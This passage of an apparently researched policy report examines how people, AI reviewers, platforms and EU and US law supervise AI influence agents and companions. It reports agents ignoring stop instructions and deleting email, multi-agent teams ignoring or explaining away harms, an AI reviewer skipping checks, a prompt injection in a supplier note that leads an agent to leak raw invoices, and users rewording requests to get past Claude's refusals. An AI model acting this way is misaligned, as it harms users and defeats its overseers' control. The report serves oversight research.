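Many people choose these relationships. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people found that 33% had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most were not replacing all their friends. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar share in an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends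 or relatives.

The companies' best argument is that these users get something they value. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research, including their own, in which talking to a companion eased loneliness because people felt heard. A companion is available at any hour and doesn't repeat secrets to classmates. A user may also want a character to be sorry to see them go, just as people enjoy sad films, and a ban on all emotional farewells would take that away.

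The evidence over longer periods is less reassuring. Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The survey can't show whether the AI made them lonelier or lonely people were more likely to seek it out.

An experiment can separate those explanations, though the closest one concerns general assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely relative to the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person, partly because they asked others for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI.

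Most participants had used AI mainly to get work done, so these results may not apply to people whose AI companion is their main source of comfort. The results do suggest that an assistant can reduce human contact simply by being useful, without guilt trips or other manipulative messages that a reviewer could flag.

Stopping an AI companion can itself cause harm. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reported reactions similar to grief. A company that notices a problem with a sales agent can pause it for a few days and lose only some revenue. But pausing a companion may do the most harm to the users who depend on it most, so a supervisor may need to change its behaviour gradually or warn users first.

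If staff had to approve a companion's messages, strangers would also be reading people's most private conversations, which many users would consider worse than an occasional clingy goodbye. Testing with simulated users, as in the study of farewells, avoids that problem. A company could run such tests before every update, and outsiders could repeat them. A user who has been talking to the same companion for two years would be harder to simulate.

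## How well people supervise agents

A campaign owner has to notice harm before they can prevent it. Most experiments on how well people notice an agent's mistakes involve agents that write code, browse the web or run errands. None of the experiments described here put anyone in charge of an influence agent, so applying their results to influence agents is an inference. Repetition probably dulls people's attention to posts much as it does to commands. Reading a post takes less expertise than reading code, but a harmful message is harder to recognise than code that doesn't run.

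### How reliance wears down a supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent gradually makes people worse at supervising it. (Mitchell also worked on the paper against fully autonomous agents.)

In their account, the problem starts with workload. The person using the agent to get something done also has to judge whether each of its steps is safe, while the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Nearly all of its requests are harmless, so approving them becomes a habit. People then take shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it is fluent or has citations. The less they read, the less they know about what the agent is doing and why, so when something goes wrong they have to work out the situation from scratch.

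People who supervise agents also lose skill over time, because the agent does the work that used to keep them in practice. A manager who has stopped writing to patients may get worse at noticing when a letter sounds cold, and a new colleague who has never written one may not learn to notice it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system does more by itself.

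Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer counts approvals as successes when training the next version of an agent, that version may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

The evidence is best for the early steps. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic disguised a dangerous command as a routine request partway through a coding session. Hyrax, a developer site, reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Testers stopped it roughly 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

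Testers who had got through that many requests may simply have been the quickest to approve. Still, the pattern matches older research on people who watch for rare signals. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people detect a smaller share of signals as the signals become rarer and as they watch for longer. Making an agent more reliable could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

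The loss of skill is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop only as a potential one, and some of the evidence they cite comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. People might also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine leaves the user to judge a page, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan. This difference makes adapting harder but doesn't rule it out, and experienced users of Claude Code do interrupt it more often than new ones.

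Many people stop requiring agents to ask for approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of the software practitioners surveyed let agents run with little active monitoring. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them the user had turned approval requests off, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what would happen to the files. These reports cover only cases where harm occurred, so they can't show how often approval prevented it.

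### What people miss when they are trying

People also miss errors when checking is their only task, so fatigue isn't the whole explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

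The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

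In the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full record and compared it with the ordinary display. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the linked checklist, instead of 271. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have contributed to this because it repeated the agent's own claims, showing a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

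Programmers were just as confident in a larger experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Participants readily found the fault when an automatic check failed. But when the faulty code passed the check, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases (39%), even though the instructions had warned them that the check covered only basic functions. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

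Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. For the flu campaign, this suggests hiring a nurse rather than a frequent chatbot user to review medical claims.

A visible failure made people more alert, but possibly not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second figure is based on only six people. Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier work turned out, though practice could also explain the improvement.

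Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving supervisors such feedback by planting known errors in the agent's output. Once a week, someone at the health department could add a draft that has the wrong minimum age for a vaccine and is blocked from going out. A reviewer who misses the error may need a break, a change of task or more training. They also suggest having people regularly do the work without AI, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved, which would rule out a campaign manager whose bonus depends on the number of vaccinations.

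### Ten thousand posts a day

Suppose a national health service gives an agent 1,000 openly labelled accounts, one for each clinic, and each account posts ten times a day. If a person needs 30 seconds to check a post, approving all 10,000 daily posts takes about 83 hours, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. Reading a random 5% takes about four hours a day.

The expected number of faulty posts that reviewers find is

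F × s × d

where F is the number of faulty posts, s is the share of posts that somebody reads, and d is the chance that a reader recognises a fault. The table assumes 20 faulty posts a day.

| Review | Hours a day | Faults found if readers recognise all of them | Faults found if readers recognise 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every post | 83 | 20 | 8 |
| Random 5% | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |

A 5% sample catches, on average, one faulty post in 20 at best. On a day with 20 faulty posts, there is about a 36% chance that the sample contains none of them. A sample is much better at catching a mistake that the agent keeps making. If the same false claim about side effects appears in 100 posts, there is a 99% chance that the sample includes at least one of them, and a reviewer who recognises the claim as false can search for the rest. Four hours of reading is therefore a reasonable way to find the agent's repeated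 mistakes, but it is unlikely to stop a single dangerous post.

Thirty seconds is a plausible time for a quick decision. In an experiment where people decided whether to approve agents' actions, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much information they saw (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). Even the best-informed people approved about a quarter of the actions they should have refused. Looking up a medical claim would take far longer than 30 seconds.

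If the agent or another program can pick out the posts most likely to be wrong, the owner can catch more errors by reading those than by reading a random sample. How well the program picks them out can matter as much as how often the agent is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 posts a day, that difference would be eight hours of reading.

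### When every post is acceptable

A reviewer who read all 10,000 posts without making a mistake could still miss the campaign's worst fault. Suppose the clinics collect comments from vaccinated patients, with permission to publish them. Seven in ten patients are glad they came. The others spent a day in bed or wish they hadn't bothered. The agent finds that happy comments bring in more bookings, so it publishes only those. Each post quotes a real patient accurately, so a reviewer has no reason to reject it. But people who follow the clinics see a thousand happy accounts and no unhappy ones, which gives the false impression that every patient was glad.

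The reviewer can't see the problem because it lies in the comments the agent left out. Dividing the posts among ten reviewers makes it even harder to spot, since each might see only happy patients and attribute that to chance.

Hossain and colleagues studied a similar problem with office agents. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send summary totals, but not raw invoices, to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and tool are permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who connects the request with the earlier copying would know to refuse.

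In one study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's rules. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
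| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer forbidden actions when they had more information. They did better with the last display than with the full log, but that difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on how several steps were connected, they approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with each. Real supervisors may do worse, since these volunteers worked for only 20 minutes and half of the actions they saw were forbidden.

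For the flu campaign, the equivalent of the last display would show that 100% of the published comments were happy, compared with 70% of those collected. A person could read that in a few seconds, but somebody has to think of making the comparison, and the agent has to keep a record of the comments it didn't use.

### Five ways to supervise the same campaign

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers not only reviewed an agent's finished work but also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work. The table applies a similar range of methods to the clinics' campaign.

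| What the owner does | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each post | The wrong age for a vaccine | The missing unhappy comments |
| Approves the plan | A decision to publish only happy comments | Choices that the plan leaves open or the agent makes later |
| Monitors totals | The gap between collected and published comments | One dangerous post among 10,000 |
| Limits spending and audiences | Forty reminders to one anxious widower | Any harm within the limits |
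| Sets stopping rules | A sudden rise in complaints | Harm that comes before the alarm, or that nobody reports |

People seem to give plans more thought than individual steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans and 3% of its requests for permission. Taste may explain part of that gap, since a person can dislike a safe plan. Approving a plan also works only if the agent follows it, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. A plan to "publish patients' comments" sounds harmless but leaves the most important choice open.

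Limits on what an agent can do save supervisors the most attention, because nobody has to make a decision while the agent stays inside them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that approval requests fell by 84% when Anthropic let Claude Code act freely within a restricted part of the user's computer. But limits protect people only from the harms they rule out. For example, a cap on messages per person stops an influence agent from pestering a widower, but not from sending him one cruel message.

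Owners may also be reluctant to set firm limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a personal assistant through a simulated day, in sessions of about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who reviewed each action blocked 60% of these, compared with 40% for those who wrote standing rules in advance.

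The main problem was how people used the rules. They could set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant asked. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Nearly half of those asked about the public post agreed to it. The "never" rules blocked everything they covered. Some participants joined later, and all of these went into the group with rules, so the groups weren't fully comparable. Even so, a health service that wants no posts about children's deaths would do better to forbid them than to have the agent ask each time.

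Checking totals is repetitive and bores people, so it suits software better. Every hour, a program can compare the number of comments collected with the number published, and alert a person only if they diverge. The same program can apply a stopping rule, such as pausing the campaign if complaints double in a day. No comparable experiment has tested stopping rules, but they clearly have to work without the agent's cooperation. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that having a takeover button doesn't prove that someone is in control.

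An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 advised combining such methods and matching them to the action. A person should have to step in at points chosen in advance according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. Owners can then relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

In the clinics' campaign, a reminder about opening hours is low-risk and easy to correct, so software could check it against the timetable. A new claim about side effects could put people off vaccines for years, even if the post were deleted, so a nurse should approve it first. The nurse might then need to read only 50 posts a day instead of 10,000 and could spend several minutes on each.

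Relaxing approval as an agent builds a good record is harder for influence than for code, because the owner may never hear from people who were misled. A record without complaints is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Zhu and Cai propose a stricter test, under which an agent gains powers only when there is evidence that its owner can detect and recover from failures. By that standard, the health service would have to find some of its planted errors, and show that it can reach the people who saw a false claim, before letting the agent make medical claims unsupervised.

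### Can AI reviewers fill the gap?

AI reviewers don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, one of them stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers stopped 143. Anthropic was preparing to make that reviewer the default for most users, so it had an interest in the result. The reviewer's success depends heavily on what it has to catch. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone further than it should, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. In an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, the reviewer missed 81% of the risky ones, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

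Faults in influence campaigns are more like the ambiguous requests. Whether a message about infecting one's grandchildren is a fair warning or emotional blackmail depends on who receives it and what other messages they have received, whereas a command that wipes a database is dangerous whoever runs it. An AI reviewer can reliably check opening hours, but its judgment of that message deserves much less trust, particularly if it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote it.

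An AI reviewer may also skip checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model reviewed drafts about companies' financial statements and could look up the original figures. The model was told how common errors were and what checking cost. In almost every review it looked up either nothing or everything, and it checked more when errors were more common. When it checked, it caught every planted error. The experiment covered only one model and one small task, but an owner who tells an AI reviewer that the agent rarely makes mistakes may get no review.

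Yan also tested having software screen the agent's actions and pass the doubtful ones to a person. The AI screener referred all seven of the assistant's unrequested actions to the user, along with only three legitimate ones. People then approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so this method blocked no more of them than having people review every action. The screener cut the number of decisions from 18 to 10, but it didn't make people any better at deciding. It might have helped more if it had explained why an action went beyond the request.

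Owners could also build a team of agents and have them check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams behave as well as a single agent. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that recommends 50 news articles. The articles were supposed to get five million views in total, and at most 5% of them could be misinformation. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

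With four of the five models, the teams' software recommended 12 to 17 percentage points more misinformation than a single agent's. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the gap was only 3 points. But Mythos Preview had the largest gap on another task, deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The share of patients with sepsis that its teams' software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent's software caught. So a model that works safely in a team on one task may not work safely in a team on another.

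Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the effect in which bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished software as a whole. When they did discover that it would harm people, they more often ignored the harm, explained it away or left it to another agent. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and trying to fix problems accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much less clear for the news recommender.

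Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what the finished system had to do to be safe, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it.

The same thing could easily happen in the clinics' campaign. One agent collects patients' comments, another picks the ones that bring in bookings, and a third writes the posts. Each does its job properly, and a reviewer that checks one post at a time will pass them all. A safety lead would be responsible for what the public ends up believing, and could tell the agent that picks comments to include negative ones.

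The comparison is limited because the teams had no human members, every agent was a Claude model, and the researchers measured success by how closely a team matched a single agent, which may itself not be safe enough. In the test closest to influence work, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, one of whom wanted to manipulate sentiment in an election. Another model rated proposals from Claude Opus 4.1 teams as less ethical than those from a single Opus 4.1 agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent. Most of the newer models had a smaller gap between teams and single agents even without an ethics lead.

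A person could also be the safety lead, writing the safety document, watching the totals and having the power to change any part of the campaign. This would take far less reading than approving posts. The person would still depend on the agents' records to know what had happened, and would need enough time away from routine approvals to think about the campaign as a whole.

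## Checks by developers, platforms and law when the campaign owner means harm

Planted errors, stopping rules and safety leads help a health service that wants to avoid hurting people. Fraudsters and covert propagandists won't adopt these safeguards, so the people they target depend on developers, platforms and the law for protection.

### When a model refuses

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic's September report on misuse describes users who persisted after refusals. In the Central African operation, Claude refused to name real people as militants in material meant to make the security forces act against them, so the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude objected to political criteria for scoring staff, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. Claude also refused several requests from the Turkish company behind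 the Malaysian system, including one over a dossier it identified as political defamation, but the company toned down its wording and continued building the system.

These refusals probably did some good, since an article that names nobody is less likely to get a particular person arrested. But they changed parts of a campaign without stopping it. In one of the report's surveillance cases, Claude declined to write a report for Chinese security work, but then responded to further requests with guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. In a related case, it complied over many sessions. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

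The report may make refusals look weaker than they are, because someone who gave up after the first refusal would probably not have become a notable case. Still, Mythos 5.1 also handled single requests better than long conversations in Anthropic's tests. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) expect refusals and content filters to work poorly whenever harm builds up over many actions. Their example is a hijacked agent that gives people sensible advice about money or health but gradually steers them by choosing what to emphasise and when.

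### Bans, and how early they come

A developer can also look at everything a user has done and close the account. Anthropic can do this early because it can see people choosing targets and writing material before they post anything. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for a surveillance vendor called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake social media identities. Anthropic found the project at its pilot stage and saw no sign that anyone had used the identities.

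Even an operation that is stopped early may have run for months. Anthropic says that it stopped the French news network before it could build an audience. The network's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network had at least 11 more weeks in which to publish.

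Users can also get around bans and country restrictions. The man behind the Bangladeshi fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects him to try again, so it has built detection based on how he works. The Kenyan operator in OpenAI's tip had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier misuse. Claude isn't available in Iran, but the Iranian propagandists got access using foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location.

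Anthropic identified nine influence operations, seven through its own investigations and detection systems and two through tips. That is a respectable record for known cases, but no one can calculate a success rate without knowing how many operations Anthropic missed.

### Models beyond the developer's reach

Developers' checks work only when the model runs on the developer's computers. With an open-weight model, the developer has no account to close, and the campaign owner can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The agent-run campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported used open-weight models, so developers could do the least about the campaigns that seem to have needed the least human help.

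A developer can still act before it releases a model, but it can't recall the model's files if it finds a problem after publishing them. Schroeder and colleagues want leading laboratories to submit their models to standardised "stress-tests" of persuasion.

European law deals unevenly with the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act, in which developers of the most advanced models protect their model files against theft because anyone who obtains the files can remove the safeguards. Publishing the files lets anyone do the same. The Act's disclosure rules apply to open-source systems, but according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), they don't cover a model released as a component for others to build on.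 The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a finished agent, who in a covert campaign may be the campaign owner.

Closing off open-weight models would also hinder research. The simulations by Orlando and colleagues and *IO Factory* both ran on them, and researchers need models they can inspect and alter to study how such campaigns work. A campaign owner with his own model still needs accounts and an audience, so the platform is the next check.

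### Looking for accounts that act together

Platforms can look for coordinated behaviour instead of judging what a post says. Suppose one account in 100 shares a given news story within an hour. Two accounts acting independently would both share it about once in 10,000 times. If the same two accounts share ten obscure stories within minutes of each other, coincidence is not a reasonable explanation, whether or not the stories are true.

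Similarities like these exposed the French network and the accounts in the UAE-linked operation that posted nearly identical graphics under one hashtag on a single day in June. Agents can avoid such similarities, for example by posing as forty neighbours who each describe a different reaction to a vaccine, in different styles and at different times of day. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that detectors could instead look for subtler patterns, such as many accounts gradually shifting towards the same story. They expect attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of a genuine movement.

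Real movements are coordinated too. When a government raises fuel prices, thousands of angry people may use the same slogan within an hour. Because such groups probably far outnumber swarms, most of the groups that even a good detector flags could be genuine. Suppose a platform has 1,000 groups of accounts that post alike, and 20 are swarms. A detector that catches 90% of the swarms and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine groups would flag 18 swarms and 49 genuine groups. If a stricter detector caught half of the swarms and flagged 1% of the genuine groups, about half of the groups it flagged would still be genuine.

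With error rates like these, a platform should investigate a flagged group before suspending it. A protest movement suspended by mistake for three weeks may get its accounts back only after the vote it was protesting about. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes.

### What platforms gain from fake accounts

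Better detectors help only if platforms want to use them. Schroeder and colleagues argue that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users can't recognise sophisticated bots well enough to leave in protest. Companies may also hesitate to offend powerful politicians, who are often among the most prolific sources of misleading material. But a platform that fills up with AI chatter will lose its users, so the researchers expect platforms to intervene only enough to keep manipulation at the level that suits their business.

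This argument is based on platforms' incentives, not on measurements of what they do. Meta did remove the Iranian network even though it had followers, but outsiders can't count the networks that a platform doesn't remove.

Many of the researchers' remedies try to change the incentives. Platforms would:

- run detectors continuously and let outsiders audit them
- publish audited figures for bot traffic
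- discount fake engagement when they rank posts and share revenue
- earn nothing from content that malicious swarms spread

App stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that don't comply. The audited figures look especially useful, because advertisers want to pay for human viewers and could pressure a platform without government involvement.

Users would get optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm and let people hide them. The researchers admit that a swarm could sabotage a shared warning system by reporting its opponents. Anthropic's report describes a similar plan, in which a China-linked operator would have many accounts report Uyghur diaspora journalists at the same time.

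Platforms could also test their detectors against simulated swarms. These tests would probably work better for posting patterns than for persuasion, because simulated audiences change their minds very differently from people.

Schroeder and colleagues want these measures to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, but don't expect them to prevent it altogether. IntelEye had to buy ten accounts for every one that worked, which suggests that costs can rise quite a lot. The company hasn't explained why the others failed, so platforms may not have caused all the failures.

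### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use a system in their work. An organisation that builds an agent for its own campaign can be both. The Act also applies to people outside the EU if they direct a system's output at people inside it.

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds | A covert foreign campaign owner |
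|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: manipulation | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Providers and deployers | Bound if he targets people in the EU |
| AI Act: disclosure | Agents reveal that they are AI; deployers label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Providers and deployers | Bound if he targets people in the EU |
| AI Act: human oversight, from December 2027 | People can monitor and stop high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Bound if his system is high-risk and he targets people in the EU |
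| AI Act: systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks such as harmful manipulation | Developers of the most advanced models | Affected only through the developer |
| EU political advertising regulation | Advertisements name their sponsor; no sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote | Sponsors, advertising firms and publishers | Barred from sponsoring advertisements then, but can hide behind fake accounts |
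| California's bot law | No hiding that a bot is a bot in order to sell something or win a vote | People who use bots to deceive Californians | Bound if he targets Californians |
| California and New York companion laws | Companions reveal that they are AI and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Companies that run companion chatbots | Bound only if he runs such a service for people there |

The manipulation ban has applied since February 2025, with penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It could clearly cover an agent that persuades people to hand over their savings. It would be harder to apply to false consensus, because a regulator would have to show that the personas distorted people's decisions and were likely to cause significant harm. Each reader may have seen only a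 few posts, and researchers struggle to measure such effects even with survey data.

There is almost no enforcement record to judge. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, which is not a strong source, reported no known formal action over a banned practice as of April 2026. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the ban only on August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

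On the same date the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). An official told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

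### Disclosure, and who can avoid it

The disclosure rules, most of which took effect in August, fit influence agents best. In its guidelines, which don't bind the courts, the European Commission says that an agent must be designed to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. This duty covers bots on social networks and agents that work in teams, and it applies even when a person might step in. An AI's messages are exempt only if people have properly reviewed them and sent them as the main participants in the conversation. A worker who taps one of three suggested replies, as on the fraudulent dating apps, probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

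Under the rule for published text, a deployer must label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must check the facts, and the public must be able to identify the responsible person or organisation. A quick grammar check doesn't count, and neither does a review by another AI. If a nurse checks the clinics' posts and the health service takes responsibility for them, the posts need no AI label. The agent must still tell residents it chats with that it is an AI.

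That exemption gives honest owners a reason to supervise, and a propagandist can't use it without revealing who is responsible. But the guidelines leave other gaps:

- A client who hires an agency without deciding how it uses AI isn't a deployer, so the rules may bind an agency like LKM but not its customers.
- People who post deepfakes on social media purely as private individuals don't have to label them.
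- A platform that only passes on other people's material has no labelling duty under these rules, though the EU's Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms duties of their own.

Enforcement is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises an agent if the same company provides both the agent and its model, or if the agent is part of a very large platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most others, including an agent that a marketing firm builds on another company's model. The Commission acknowledges that enforcement depends on member states giving those authorities enough resources.

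California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August and requires large AI companies to offer tools for detecting their systems' output. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that only some companies complied when the publication Indicator tested them. The act covers images, video and audio, so it wouldn't help someone arguing with a persona by text.

### Political advertisements, bots and companions

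The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and restricts the use of personal data to target them. It works through the businesses that sell and publish advertisements, which can ask who is paying. A false persona that posts an opinion as its own doesn't buy an advertisement, and the regulation exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity. If somebody secretly pays for the post, it may well count as advertising, but an investigator has to find the payment first. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU as the rules took effect, which leaves honest parties with fewer ways to reach voters openly but doesn't affect networks of fake accounts.

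California's bot law, in force since 2019, comes closest to describing a covert influence agent. It applies only to attempts to influence a purchase or a vote. That covers both of the Kenyan operator's lines of work, retail and politics, but it may not cover a bot that spreads distrust of courts or harasses a journalist until she resigns.

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and California requires them for users the company knows are minors. Both laws concentrate on disclosure and self-harm, and a companion that has said it is an AI can still plead with a user not to leave.

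Several of these laws therefore formally apply to a covert foreign owner. To enforce them, an authority has to identify the owner and then find an entity it can fine or a person it can arrest. LKM is a realistic target because it has an address in France, unlike the UAE officials whom Anthropic connects with the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. In practice, authorities mostly have to work through companies within their reach, and even those companies don't always cooperate fully. For example, EU DisinfoLab reports that most mainstream chatbots will retrieve material from sanctioned Russian state media if a user asks.

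### An overseer who works for the campaign owner

The AI Act's human oversight rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for these systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, so the rules should eventually cover a party's persuasion agent, but probably not a shop's sales agent or the flu campaign.

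Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the rules, once in force, will suit agents. Providers must design a system so that people can understand, override and stop it. But deployers, who decide what an agent may do and are closest to its work, have much lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if serious risks appear. The researchers think the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice.

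The rules also assume that a person can follow what an agent is doing and stop it in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues object that agents act too fast for this and may do things nobody can reverse. Irreversibility may be the worse problem for an influence agent, since stopping the clinics' agent wouldn't undo a false claim people have already read.

A malicious owner poses a more basic problem, because Article 14, the Act's main provision on oversight, concerns whether people can control the system. The exiled Iranian opposition's reviewers could control theirs, and they used that control to benefit the movement. The ban on manipulation, the duty to disclose, or somebody outside the movement would have had to protect the activist's contacts.

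Developers of the most advanced models have duties that don't depend on the campaign owner's goodwill. The code of practice lists harmful manipulation among four risks they should always assess, and the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the code. Gardhouse and colleagues think restricting access and releasing models in stages could help. But once a user has access, those measures give the developer no control over the agent that user builds.

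### Anonymity, free speech and the power to silence

The most direct way to stop false personas would be to make everyone prove who they are. Schroeder and colleagues see stronger proof of identity as one of the most promising ways to raise the cost of mass manipulation, but they also list objections: dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if they can't speak anonymously, millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and a swarm can hijack verified accounts.

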